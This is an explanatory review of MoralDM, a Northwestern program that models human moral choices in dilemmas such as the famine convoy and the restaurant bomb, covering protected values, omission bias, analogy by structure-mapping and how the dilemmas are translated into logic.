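# Computational models of human moral judgement that combine analogy with qualitative weighing of outcomes

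## What do these models try to explain, and what are they made of?

Computational models of moral judgement are programs that take a description of a moral dilemma, work through it in explicit steps and return a choice, which researchers compare with the choices of human participants. Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues at Northwestern University introduced one such program, MoralDM, in 2008. They wanted it to reproduce human judgements that counting the lives saved and lost would fail to predict. MoralDM combines a coarse comparison of outcomes, rules about values that people refuse to trade, and analogy with dilemmas already solved.

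### The convoy dilemma

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, open with a dilemma from a 1999 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. During a famine in Africa, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp when you learn of a second camp with more people. Diverting the trucks would save 1000 lives in the second camp but cause 100 deaths in the first. Participants had to say whether they would divert them.

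Any model that maximises the number of lives saved diverts the convoy, since 900 more people survive that way. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, reports that 63 per cent of participants left the convoy on its course, and a later book chapter, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2011), gives the same figure. More than a third of participants answered as the count of lives predicts, so a model that always leaves the convoy alone correctly describes only the majority.

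Baron and Mark Spranca propose that people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for other goods whatever the gain, and that these values come from rules about actions. Someone can then refuse to cause 100 deaths without being obliged to spend every waking hour preventing deaths elsewhere. Dehghani follows Baron and Spranca in rejecting another explanation, that people weigh outcomes but give a human life infinite value, so that no number of lives saved can compensate for taking one. If people really gave some value infinite weight, they would spend all their effort and money on promoting it and neglect everything else, and they plainly don't.

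### What kind of model this is

Philosophers call a judgement utilitarian when it depends only on how good or bad the outcomes are in total for everyone affected. A deontological judgement depends at least partly on the act itself, such as whether it breaks a promise or kills someone. Diverting the convoy is the utilitarian answer. Leaving it alone fits a deontological rule against causing deaths, but a person can give that answer without holding any such theory, perhaps only because harm through action feels worse to them than harm through inaction. In the work on MoralDM, the two words describe ways of reaching a choice, and the program can use either, depending on the dilemma.

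A second distinction, between normative and descriptive models, matters more for interpreting the results. A normative model specifies what people ought to choose, while a descriptive model predicts what they do choose. The rule of maximising lives saved can be used as either, and the convoy result counts against it only as a descriptive model. A utilitarian can accept the 63 per cent figure and still hold that most participants made a mistake.

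MoralDM is descriptive, so its choices count as correct when they match the choice most participants made. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) write that solutions to moral dilemmas depend on the norms of whoever is deciding, so they take the majority's decision in the original study as the right answer. Dehghani uses "correct" more loosely. He wants to build such models both to understand how moral thinking works and because robots are entering medicine and the military, where they need to make "morally correct judgments". The second aim also requires an argument that the majority is right, which a descriptive model can't provide.

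MoralDM is also meant as a cognitive model, so it has to reach its answers by steps that resemble, at some level of description, the steps people take. That is a stronger claim than prediction, because a lookup table of past survey answers could predict majorities quite well without explaining how anyone reaches a judgement. Dehghani draws on the psychologist Elke Weber, who distinguishes several modes of decision. In calculation-based decisions, a person works out which option has the best outcome. In recognition-based decisions, the person recognises the situation as a familiar kind and applies whatever goes with that kind, which may be a rule, a remembered case or the duties of a social role. Affect-based decisions rest on an immediate emotional reaction. MoralDM covers calculation and recognition but has no component for emotion, even though Dehghani notes that people often respond with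 anger or disgust when someone challenges a protected value.

### Programs that give advice

Earlier programs also reasoned about ethics from cases, but for a different purpose. Bruce McLaren's Truth-Teller compares pairs of cases in which somebody must decide whether to tell the truth. His later program, SIROCCO, predicts which stored cases and principles are relevant to a new dilemma in engineering ethics. According to Dehghani and colleagues, both programs draw a user's attention to ethical considerations and arguments, and the user makes the decision.

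Anderson's *MedEthEx* presents a program that advises health care workers and is built on Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in medical ethics. It handles dilemmas between conflicting prima facie duties, which are binding unless a weightier duty overrides them. The program derives a principle for settling the conflict from training cases, then applies it to new cases to find the correct course of action. "Correct" is normative here, because a nurse who consults an adviser wants to know what to do, rather than what most survey participants think.

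Dehghani and colleagues say that they use prior cases as McLaren does, "but to guide the system's own reasoning, rather than give advice". They add that none of these advisers was designed to capture the effect of protected values. According to Dehghani, the advisers are meant to encode expert ethical knowledge, whereas MoralDM is meant to model how average people reason, so it is tested against experimental data.

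That choice of target avoids one of the obstacles that McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) describes. Philosophers have never agreed on the best ethical theory, so anyone building an adviser has to pick one and defend it, but a descriptive model doesn't require this. Another obstacle from the chapter remains, because abstract moral principles can't be applied to particular situations by formal deduction. MoralDM does contain formal rules, but they don't resolve some dilemmas, which is largely why it also uses analogy.

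### Analogy as alignment

MoralDM uses "analogy" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does, taken from the structure-mapping theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. In this theory, drawing an analogy means matching the relations in one description to the relations in another, even if the things related are quite different. Relations that connect other relations, such as one event causing another, count for more than isolated resemblances.

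In another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, a programme to combat traffic accidents saves 50 lives a year in one area. The same money could save 200 lives in another area, but the 50 in the first would be lost. This case has no trucks, refugees or famine, so its surface similarity to the convoy dilemma is low, but its structural similarity is high. The money corresponds to the convoy and the two areas to the two camps; in both cases, moving the resource causes a larger group to live and a smaller group to die. Suppose the traffic case is already solved and its record includes the decision to leave the money where it is. The convoy description has no counterpart to that decision yet, but the alignment suggests one, which is to leave the convoy where it is. A statement carried over in this way is called a candidate inference, a conjecture about the new case that may be false.

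People also reason by analogy outside the laboratory. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues give the example of American policymakers who compared intervening in Vietnam with the Korean War. China had entered the Korean War against the United States, so they worried that it would respond with force again. Analogy is attractive because it produces a definite expectation from a single precedent, but that expectation is unreliable if the precedent is poorly chosen.

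The past case that looks most like a new one can be the wrong precedent. Blass and Forbus cite a pair of dilemmas in which a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests. In one, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it kills one person; in the other, someone can throw a person onto the bomb. The objects are nearly identical, yet participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second. A program that copied its answer from the most similar-looking old case would get one of the two wrong.

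### How MoralDM runs

The program handles a dilemma in this order, according to the 2008 account:

1. An experimenter rewrites the dilemma in simplified English. A language system, EA NLU, translates the sentences into predicate calculus, a logical notation for stating that a certain order, for instance, causes certain deaths. The translation is only semi-automatic, because the experimenter chooses among possible readings where a sentence is ambiguous.
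2. A fixed set of rules checks whether the dilemma involves a protected value. Other rules pick out features of its causal structure, such as whether the action works on the thing that threatens harm or on a possible victim.
3. The order-of-magnitude module adds up the outcomes of each choice and classes the relation between the totals as close, smaller or far apart. A protected value makes this comparison coarser. In the convoy case the program ends up treating the two totals as close, despite the hundreds of lives between them.
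4. Two modules then run in parallel. The first-principles module applies explicit rules; with a protected value at stake and the totals close, it selects the choice that does not violate the value, which here is to leave the convoy alone. The analogical module compares the dilemma with every solved case in the case library and selects the choice that most of the acceptable matches support.
5. If both modules return the same choice, that is the output. If only one returns a choice, the program uses it. If they return different choices, the rules win, and if neither returns anything, the program has no answer.
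6. The program can store the solved dilemma in the case library, where it becomes a precedent for later ones.

All of this relies on a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts, most of them from ResearchCyc, Cycorp's large collection of everyday knowledge in logical form. The knowledge base supplies background that experimenters would not think to enter by hand. For example, the program uses it to look up that dying is a bad outcome and being saved is a good one.

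The two modules in step 4 run in parallel but are not fully independent. Both use the coarse comparison from step 3, so a mistake in it can cause errors in both. The analogical module uses it to discard any precedent whose totals compare differently from those in the new dilemma. That module also can't work while the case library is empty, so the rules must solve the first dilemma.

In step 5, the rules win every disagreement, so analogy determines the final choice only when the rules return nothing. This is a small role for a model that emphasizes analogy, and Dehghani enlarged it in 2009. In the revised version, when the two modules return different choices, the program checks how closely the dilemma resembles its nearest precedent. If the resemblance is very close, the program follows the precedent instead of the rules.

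Accounts also differ on the order in which the original program's two modules ran. Blass and Forbus write that it compared a new dilemma with all known cases before doing any first-principles reasoning, whereas the 2008 papers describe the two modules as running in parallel. Under the 2008 procedure for combining the results, the order would not change the output. It matters more to anyone who reads the architecture as a claim about which step people perform first.

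In one of the published tests, Dehghani and colleagues added only correct decisions, meaning those that matched the participants' choices, to the program's store of experience. The program's mistakes in that test therefore could not become precedents for later decisions.

### Where the model came from

The idea of combining precedents with rules predates MoralDM. Patrick Winston, at MIT, described how a program could answer questions about one situation by using another as a precedent in *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* (1979), with *Hamlet* and *Macbeth* as his example. His 1982 article on learning principles from precedents and exercises used both precedents and rules to reason about a situation, and Dehghani and colleagues cite it as an inspiration. They note that Winston had no large ready-made knowledge base, and that tools for language and analogy have improved since.

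Those tools came largely from Northwestern. Forbus, Brian Falkenhainer and Gentner worked on the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a 1980s program that carries out the alignment Gentner's theory describes. MoralDM uses SME for every comparison between cases. Forbus's Qualitative Reasoning Group studies how to reason about quantities without exact numbers, and the coarse comparison of outcomes follows that approach. Engineers had used order-of-magnitude methods for tasks such as finding faults in circuits, and Dehghani describes MoralDM as the first model to apply the formalism to cognitive modelling.

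Three papers presented the program in 2008. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* addressed AI researchers. *MoralDM*, which had the psychologist Rumen Iliev as an additional author, went to a cognitive science conference. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues wrote *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* for a workshop on qualitative reasoning. The papers describe essentially one system and test it on overlapping sets of dilemmas, so their results are not three independent confirmations.

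Dehghani's 2009 dissertation revised how the program settles disagreements and added experiments with Iranian and American participants on whether a culture's stories shape its members' moral choices. The 2011 chapter on MoralDM appeared alongside McLaren's chapter in a volume on machine ethics edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped build MedEthEx.

Blass and Forbus resumed the work in 2015, mainly because comparing each new dilemma with every stored one becomes impractical as memory grows and is an implausible account of how people remember. Their version first retrieves a few promising cases and runs the detailed comparison only on those. It can also merge similar cases into analogical generalisations, in which shared facts count for more than facts particular to one case. It reverses the earlier priority between the modules by using a small amount of rule-based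 reasoning to prepare the description of the dilemma and analogy to make the choice.

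## Which human judgements depart from adding up consequences?

Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM on dilemmas from two psychology papers. Twelve came from Ritov and Baron's 1999 paper, including the convoy dilemma, in which someone can prevent a larger harm only by causing a smaller one of the same kind. Four more, including the bomb in the restaurant, came from Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich, who varied whether the rescuer acts on the threat or on a victim. The MoralDM team wanted the majority's answer to each dilemma, but the psychologists were mostly looking for differences between groups of participants or between versions of a dilemma.

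### Values people refuse to trade

Psychologists usually detect a protected value with one question. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) asked participants about "causing the extinction of fish species". Participants could answer that they do not object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Anyone who picked the last answer counted as holding a protected value for fish species.

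Baron and Spranca propose in *Protected Values* (1997) that these values are rules about actions. Such rules should make people insensitive to quantity, and holders are more likely than others to call the extinction of one species as wrong as the extinction of five. The rules should also bind the holder personally. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner describe people with a protected value for forests who say they should not buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. Holders do give consequences some weight. When Baron and Spranca asked what people would pay to save endangered species, holders' answers depended on the chance of success, though less than other people's did.

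These values are common, at least in what people say. Baron and Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia, who called the actions unacceptable, however great the benefit, 57 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 28 per cent for eating tuna caught by boats that kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river. Lim and Baron found that the values people protect also differ between Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

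Philip Tetlock studies a related phenomenon, which he calls sacred values. According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), people who have to put a price on their children or on their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive as well as hard. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one such as money. Tetlock calls a conflict between two sacred values tragic. The convoy dilemma sets lives against lives, so it is tragic in his sense, and disgust at pricing a life can't explain why people don't divert the trucks. The MoralDM papers use Baron's and Tetlock's ideas more or less interchangeably, but for this dilemma the relevant idea is Baron's rule against causing a particular harm.

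### Causing a smaller harm to prevent a larger one

In another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but two species downstream would die out. Participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of extinctions they would accept for opening it. Dividing that number by 20 gives a threshold, normally between 0 and 1. Somebody who only counts species would accept up to 19 extinctions, a threshold of 0.95. Ritov and Baron found lower thresholds among participants with a protected value for fish species, and some participants would not sacrifice even one species to save the 20.

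Baron and Leshner repeated the test with 63 people and eight dilemmas of this form, including the convoy and the dam. People who held the protected value again gave lower thresholds. The correlation between holding the value and the threshold averaged −0.18 across dilemmas. Across participants, the share of values a person protected correlated at −0.35 with that person's mean threshold, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in mean thresholds. Baron and Leshner add that answering one question may have influenced answers to the other.

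Baron and Leshner treat a low threshold as omission bias, while Bartels and Medin treat it as insensitivity to quantity. These are different traits, though either can produce a low average threshold. Someone who would divert the convoy at 300 deaths but not at 301 weighs a death they cause more than three times as heavily as a death they fail to prevent. That is a strong omission bias, but this person is paying close attention to the numbers. Someone who refuses to divert it at any number of deaths is insensitive to quantity in the strict sense.

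### Did most participants refuse?

According to the MoralDM papers, human judgements do depart from adding up consequences. Dehghani and colleagues write that most participants left the money where it was in the traffic dilemma, and that utility theories fail to predict participants' responses in all twelve dilemmas. Their figure for the convoy dilemma is the 63 per cent already mentioned.

Psychologists who describe the same study are more cautious. Bartels and Medin write that "some participants would not open the dam". In a review of the field, *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015) report that participants with the protected value were less likely to open it. That difference could exist even if most people in both groups opened the dam.

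A small replication casts some doubt on the majority. Bartels and Medin gave three of the dilemmas, in the original format, to 37 Northwestern students, and *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) reports the means. In the convoy dilemma, the mean threshold was 0.57 for the 78 per cent of students with a protected value and 0.75 for the rest, or about 0.61 overall. Anyone who refuses to divert the convoy at 100 deaths must have a threshold below 0.1. If a share *p* refused, and nobody's threshold exceeded 1, the group mean could be at most 0.1*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.9*p*. A mean of 0.61 therefore limits *p* to about 0.43. So, assuming that the students answered the two questions consistently, most of them would have diverted the convoy. The same arithmetic puts refusals below half even among those with the protected value.

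The means for the other two dilemmas are inconclusive. Based on them, up to 55 per cent of the students could have refused to open the dam, and up to 58 per cent could have refused to give up 100 square miles of a national park to save 1000 square miles of similar forest.

The answers of thirty-seven students from one university suggest that the majority answer to the convoy dilemma, and therefore the answer MoralDM should reproduce, could differ between samples, but they don't overturn the 63 per cent figure. The difference between people who hold the protected value and people who don't has held up in every sample described so far, although Bartels and Medin had too few non-holders to establish it in the convoy dilemma.

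### The question can reverse the result

Bartels and Medin gave another 37 students the same dilemmas in a format adapted from Connolly and Reb. These students answered five yes-or-no questions instead of naming a threshold. The questions were whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. The highest number they accepted, again divided by 20, served as the threshold.

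| Dilemma | Naming a threshold: no protected value | Naming a threshold: protected value | Five questions: no protected value | Five questions: protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Forest | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

In the new format, the holders had higher thresholds. In both formats, the differences were statistically reliable for the forest and the dam but not for the convoy.

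Bartels and Medin explain the reversal by attention. When people are asked outright whether to open the dam, they focus on the difference between causing no harm and causing some. They infer from a series of rising numbers that some trade is expected, so they focus on the balance of gains and losses, and those who care most about fish then care most about saving the larger number. The experiment did not measure attention, so this remains an interpretation. Baron has pointed out to them that answers at the two ends of the scale may express only a preference for acting or not acting, regardless of quantity. Whatever the explanation, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protected value simply stops people from counting outcomes.

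Showing people both options has a similar effect. In Bartels (2008), moral rules affected approval of harmful decisions when participants judged a decision in isolation. When they judged both decisions together, total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. The dissertation reports an item about children that people with the protected value rated on an eight-point approval scale. Those who judged the options separately gave the harmful action a mean of 2.2 and the refusal to act 3.6. Others, who saw the options side by side, gave the action 5.2 and the refusal 3.6.

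People sometimes depart from counting lives even when neither option breaks a rule against harm. Bartels also asked students which of two cities to treat after an anthrax attack. Treating one would save 15 of 175 people, and treating the other would save 14 of 17. In such choices, people sometimes prefer to save the smaller number because it is a larger proportion of those at risk. A model that departs from counting only for protected values could not explain this preference.

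### How absolute is a protected value?

Baron and Leshner tested this by challenging people. The 50 students they interviewed could think of a benefit great enough to justify the act for 53 per cent of the values they had called absolute, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of those answers. In the later study of 63 people, two groups tried to think of counterexamples for half of the items. Their rate of protected values on those items fell from 48 to 34 per cent. On the unchallenged items, it barely changed, from 46 to 47 per cent.

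Lowering the risk of harm changed more people's decisions. Another 49 participants played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat, with various possible benefits and harms, from stomach aches to extinctions. In cases where they had said that no amount of harm was acceptable (a protected value), they still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. Approval fell to about 8 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten. In cases without a protected value, the approval rates were 86 and 34 per cent.

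People might treat a probability of one in ten million as zero, in which case accepting it would not violate the value. Baron and Leshner therefore ran a last experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Larger amounts reduced acceptance, and this effect did not differ significantly between protected and unprotected values. This is fairly direct evidence against strict insensitivity to quantity. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

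The values may not be very stable either. Bartels gave participants the same 23 protected-value questions twice in one academic quarter, and the average correlation between a person's two answers to a question was only 0.35. MoralDM treats a value as protected or unprotected for a whole culture, which is a reasonable simplification for predicting the majority's judgement but can't represent a person whose answers change within a quarter.

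### Is it really about acting and not acting?

Connolly and Reb found no omission bias in decisions about vaccines that prevent a disease but have harmful side effects. Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data in which the bias did appear. They also tested whether people favour whatever is normal, and found a small bias of that kind that could not explain omission bias. They concluded that omission bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. Some of their participants leaned towards action. Baron and Ritov argue that omission bias deserves concern even if only a substantial minority show it. That is a sensible position for policy, but it poses a problem for anyone who scores a model against majority judgements.

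Protected values can also push people to act. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave 78 students four environmental problems, each with a choice between acting and letting a default take its course. One option had a certain outcome and the other a risky outcome with the same expected value. Students with many protected values chose action 66 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for students with few. Only students with few protected values changed their choices according to whether the description mentioned lives saved or lives lost.

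The conflict with Ritov and Baron may arise partly because the studies measured protected values differently. Tanner and Medin counted a value as protected when participants agreed that people should do something however small the benefits, which is a duty to act. Ritov and Baron asked about a ban on causing harm. Plausibly, people with the first kind of value would lean more towards action than people with the second. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009), Baron and Ritov argue that absolute duties to act are relatively rare, since such a duty could create infinite obligations, and they again find that protected values are associated with omission bias.

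In an unpublished study with Chun-Hui Miao, Tanner and Medin used Ritov and Baron's method and got the usual result, but participants rarely mentioned a moral prohibition. Those who refused to give up the national park often said that it might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to defend parks against loggers. These people did not accept that the two forests were equivalent. A program that used a rule against causing harm would correctly predict their refusal, but the rule would not match the reasons they gave.

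Choosing is also different from judging someone else's choice. In *The omission strategy*, participants judge a poisoner more harshly than someone who withholds the antidote, even when intentions and outcomes are the same. The paper proposes that this pattern of condemnation could explain why people choose omissions themselves. MoralDM predicts what a person would choose in a dilemma, so data on blame test it only indirectly.

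### Moving the bomb or moving the person

Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, studied a departure from adding up consequences that does not depend on a difference between acting and refraining. They call acting on the thing that threatens harm an "agent intervention" and acting on a possible victim a "patient intervention". The "agent" here is the bomb or the train, not the person deciding.

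Their first experiment used answers from 56 students in Göttingen. Each student read four dilemmas, about a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo, either all in the agent version or all in the patient version, and rated whether a person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). The numbers at risk were the same in both versions: ten bus passengers against two, nine restaurant guests against one, four patients against one, and six soldiers against three. In all four dilemmas, students tended to recommend the agent intervention and advise against the patient intervention. Ratings for the two versions differed by 1.71 standard deviations, which is a very large difference.

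Waldmann and Dieterich explain this by what people compare. Someone considering whether to redirect a train compares where it will go with and without the intervention, which brings in everybody on both tracks. Someone considering whether to throw a guest onto a bomb compares that guest living with that guest dying, and so pays less attention to the nine other guests and gives them less weight. Waldmann and Dieterich call this narrowing of attention intervention myopia.

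An older explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It permits harm foreseen as a side effect of a good act but forbids the same harm as a means. In the patient versions, the victim is a means, because the guest's body has to absorb the blast. The harm to the victim on the patio is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the patio were empty. The first experiment therefore could not distinguish between the two explanations.

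A second experiment tested separately whether it matters that the victims are used as a means and what the intervention acts on. Each of 123 students read one version of the train dilemma. In a new version, the side track loops back to the main line, so the train would return and hit the ten passengers if a bus with two people did not stop it. The two people are now a means, but the intervention still acts on the train. Students gave this version a mean rating of 4.74, almost the same as the 4.85 for the ordinary side track, so using the two people as a means made hardly any difference. The mean was clearly lower, at 3.73, for the patient version, in which the intervention acts on the smaller bus instead of the train. In that version, a truck pushes cars that push the bus into the train's path.

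That result does not rule out the doctrine of double effect. Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman had also tested looping tracks, and their participants' responses fell between those for the side-effect and patient versions. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this to the study's wording, which compared the man on the loop to a heavy object. They also accept that people may object to using others as a means, because every patient intervention in their experiments uses someone that way. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that the distinctions between means and side effect, action and omission, and contact and no contact first affect ordinary judgements about what someone caused and intended, and that moral judgements are based on those. If so, people's moral judgements could fit the pattern of double effect even if they have no such principle.

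Whether harm is direct or indirect may also affect people's judgements. Edward Royzman and Baron asked participants about a missile heading for an airliner. Participants preferred moving the airliner behind a private jet to moving the jet into the missile's path, which Royzman and Baron took as a preference for indirect harm. Waldmann and Dieterich reply that people focus on whichever aircraft they move, so moving the airliner looks like a rescue and moving the jet looks like a killing. They also note that students recommended redirecting a train even though this directly harms the people on the side track.

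Two details affect how well these experiments can serve as a target for a program. The gap between versions appeared in both experiments, but students in the first leaned against acting on the patient, while those in the second leaned towards it, with an average of 3.73, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The experimenters also kept the two versions apart, because in their pilot work people who saw both noticed the resemblance and carried their answer over from one to the other, which removed the effect. Dehghani and colleagues wrongly describe the participants as choosing between the two versions, and in one passage they reverse the finding, writing that people are more utilitarian when they act on the patient.

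### What a model has to reproduce

The evidence supports some of these effects well enough to count a miss against a model:

- With the numbers held equal, people accept acting on the threat more readily than acting on a victim. This held in four dilemmas and again with a new sample.
- People who protect a value name a lower limit on the harm they would cause to prevent a larger harm of the same kind. The correlation is modest, and it depends on asking for the limit outright.
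- Quantities and probabilities still matter to people who call a value absolute. A model in which a protected value cancels all sensitivity to outcomes is wrong about them.

Other effects are too uncertain for a match or a miss to mean much:

- Most people refuse to act in Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. The convoy figure of 63 per cent supports this, and the replication with 37 students points the other way.
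- Protected values make people less sensitive to quantity. The question format can reverse this, and comparing both options side by side can remove the effect of the rule.
- People prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts as such. Direct causation may explain much of the preference, and some people prefer to act.
- People object to harm as a means more than to harm as a side effect, even when the act works on the threat in both cases. Waldmann and Dieterich found no reliable difference, while Hauser, Young and Cushman did.

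## How is a moral dilemma turned into something a program can reason about?

MoralDM can't read the ordinary English that participants read, so it depends on the experimenter's simplified version and on EA NLU's translation of that version into logic. The choices people make in either step can affect the program's answer, so they also affect how much a match between the program's answers and the participants' answers proves.

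### Rewording the dilemma

Bartels and Medin reprint Ritov and Baron's original wording of the convoy dilemma. In this version, aeroplanes are not an option, and diverting the trucks would save 1000 people, but 100 others in the first camp "will die as a result".

Dehghani prints the four sentences that EA NLU received instead. The first sets the scene, and the second is "1000 people in a second refugee camp will die." The third states that the reader can save these people by ordering the convoy to go to the second camp. The last is "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp."

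The program's version omits the aeroplanes and Ritov and Baron's follow-up question about the largest acceptable harm. It also makes some links explicit. Participants had to infer from the word "save" that the 1000 people would otherwise die, whereas the program receives those deaths as a fact. "As a result" becomes a claim that the order causes the 100 deaths.

Another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas concerns an office that funds a factory with 50 workers. The office could move the money to a factory with 500 workers, which will otherwise close. Participants had to infer that the 500 would lose their jobs if their factory closed. The simplified version adds a sentence in which the closure causes their unemployment.

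*EA NLU* (Tomai and Forbus, 2009) describes similar changes to the dam dilemma. Most fit the sentences to patterns that the system's grammar supports, but some leave out details that do not directly affect how MoralDM represents the situation. The 20 species "threatened with extinction" became species that "will be extinct", which turns a risk into a certainty. Some participants may have refused to open the dam because they doubted that all 20 species would die out, and the rewording removes that reason.

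### The convoy in logic

EA NLU turns the four sentences about the convoy into 44 logical statements. The table shows the most important ones with shortened names. In the original, each name includes a number that distinguishes, for example, one refugee camp from the other. The first word inside a pair of brackets usually names a relation, and the words after it name the things it relates.

| Statement | In words |
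|---|---|
| `(isa selecting SelectingSomething)` | There is an event of choosing. `isa` puts a thing in a category. |
| `(choices selecting order)` | One option is to give the order. |
| `(choices selecting inaction)` | The other option is inaction. |
| `(isa inaction (InactionFn order))` | The inaction consists of not giving that order. `InactionFn` turns an action into its omission. |
| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting inaction) die-A)` | Choosing inaction leads to the event die-A. `chosenItem` marks the option chosen, and `causes-PropSit` links a fact to an event it brings about. |
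| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem selecting order) save)` | Choosing the order leads to a rescue. |
| `(relationInstanceMember objectOfStateChange die-A them)` | Everyone in the group "them" dies in die-A. `objectOfStateChange` marks whoever undergoes the change, and `relationInstanceMember` applies this to each member. |
| `(cardinality them 1000)` | That group has 1000 members. |
| `(causes-SitProp order (and (isa die-B Dying) … (cardinality people 100) …))` | The order causes a second event of dying, in a group of 100. `causes-SitProp` links an event to the facts it brings about, and `and` joins those facts. |

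Without the trucks and the famine, this would describe many other dilemmas equally well. In the *MoralDM* paper, Dehghani and colleagues print the same statements about the choice, with the same identifying numbers, as their encoding of the traffic dilemma. Two separate translations would be unlikely to produce identical numbers, so this is probably a mistake made in preparing the figure. A correct encoding would presumably still have a similar structure, which the program needs to draw an analogy between food aid and road safety.

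The full listing also mistakenly places the 100 deaths in the camp that the order sends the convoy to, although the English sentence places them in the first camp. EA NLU, or the person guiding it, apparently matched "the first refugee camp" to the wrong camp. The mistake probably doesn't affect the choice, because MoralDM compares how many people die, not where they die.

### How EA NLU produces the statements

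EA NLU first parses each sentence separately, working out which words form phrases and how the phrases fit together. Its grammar accepts only fairly simple constructions but puts no fixed limit on vocabulary. Tomai and Forbus accepted the restricted grammar because they wanted to represent a wide range of ideas, even if an experimenter can express each idea in only a few ways.

The system then looks up the possible meanings of each word in the ResearchCyc knowledge base. Each meaning is a template with slots for the subject and the object. For "save", the templates include ones for storing a computer file, rescuing someone and keeping something. With the Northwestern group's own additions, the knowledge base contained around 2 million facts when Tomai and Forbus described it. Most of its terms are not specific to moral dilemmas, so the modellers did not have to invent a symbol for rescue.

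Next, the experimenter resolves the ambiguities by selecting the correct parses and meanings from those the interface displays. For example, the experimenter may need to specify what kind of relation the word "in" expresses. According to Dehghani, experimenters choose only between meanings of individual terms and between simple grammatical attachments, and never have to edit the complex formulas that the system builds from these choices.

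EA NLU combines the selected meanings into a description of the whole text using discourse representation theory, a method from linguistics that keeps facts, expected events and possibilities in separate compartments. The deaths of the 1000 people go into the compartment for expected events. The order and the rescue go into the one for possibilities, because the sentence about them contains "can".

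None of the four sentences mentions a choice, so EA NLU has to infer one. A rescue has to be from something, and the expected deaths fit. The sentence about the rescue also addresses "you" and describes the rescue as possible. From these clues, EA NLU infers that the reader must choose whether to give the order. It then adds not giving the order as a separate option and attaches the 1000 deaths to it.

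MoralDM starts this inference by querying for a choice between an action and a matching inaction, each with an outcome. EA NLU works backwards from the query to the sentences. Tomai and Forbus tested whether such queries could also replace the experimenter's manual selections. They let the system assume whichever readings would make the query true, a method called abduction. Four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas each had between 16 and 27 sets of possible readings, giving from about 63,000 to nearly 700 million combinations. The system found an answer to the query every time, after making at most about 105,000 assumptions.

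That is a good result for efficiency, but Tomai and Forbus do not report how often the system's readings matched those a person would choose. The method also favours readings that contain a choice between acting and not acting. This is reasonable when every text is a dilemma, but it might produce such a choice from a text about something else.

### How far does this prevent tailoring?

Modellers usually write the logical descriptions themselves and know which answer they want, so they may describe each example in whatever way makes the program succeed, perhaps without noticing. Dehghani and colleagues call this risk tailorability. Analogy is especially vulnerable to it because SME scores two cases by the relations they share. Somebody who wants the convoy and traffic dilemmas to match can describe them with the same relations.

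EA NLU makes it harder for an experimenter to tailor the representation of a dilemma to get a desired result. The vocabulary comes largely from outside the project, so an experimenter can select the wrong meaning of "save" but cannot easily invent a convenient one. The same translation rules also apply to every text. The Northwestern group used the system to model how people assign blame and learn new concepts as well, so its conventions were not developed only for moral dilemmas.

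However, the experimenters still wrote the simplified English, and they knew how participants had answered. EA NLU could not translate 8 of Ritov and Baron's 12 dilemmas, so Dehghani and colleagues encoded those by hand. The other four dilemmas came from Waldmann and Dieterich, so half of the sixteen had hand-made encodings. Dehghani and colleagues also used the twelve Ritov and Baron dilemmas to show that analogy can supply answers where the rules fail, so that evidence depends partly on descriptions with little protection against tailoring.

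In 2015, Blass and Forbus ran eight versions of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas through EA NLU and then adjusted the output by hand. For example, they added that a bus's passengers die when a trolley hits the bus. This addition is harmless in itself because any reader would infer it, but someone still had to decide which obvious consequences to supply. Blass and Forbus also added the right decision and a reason for it to each solved case.

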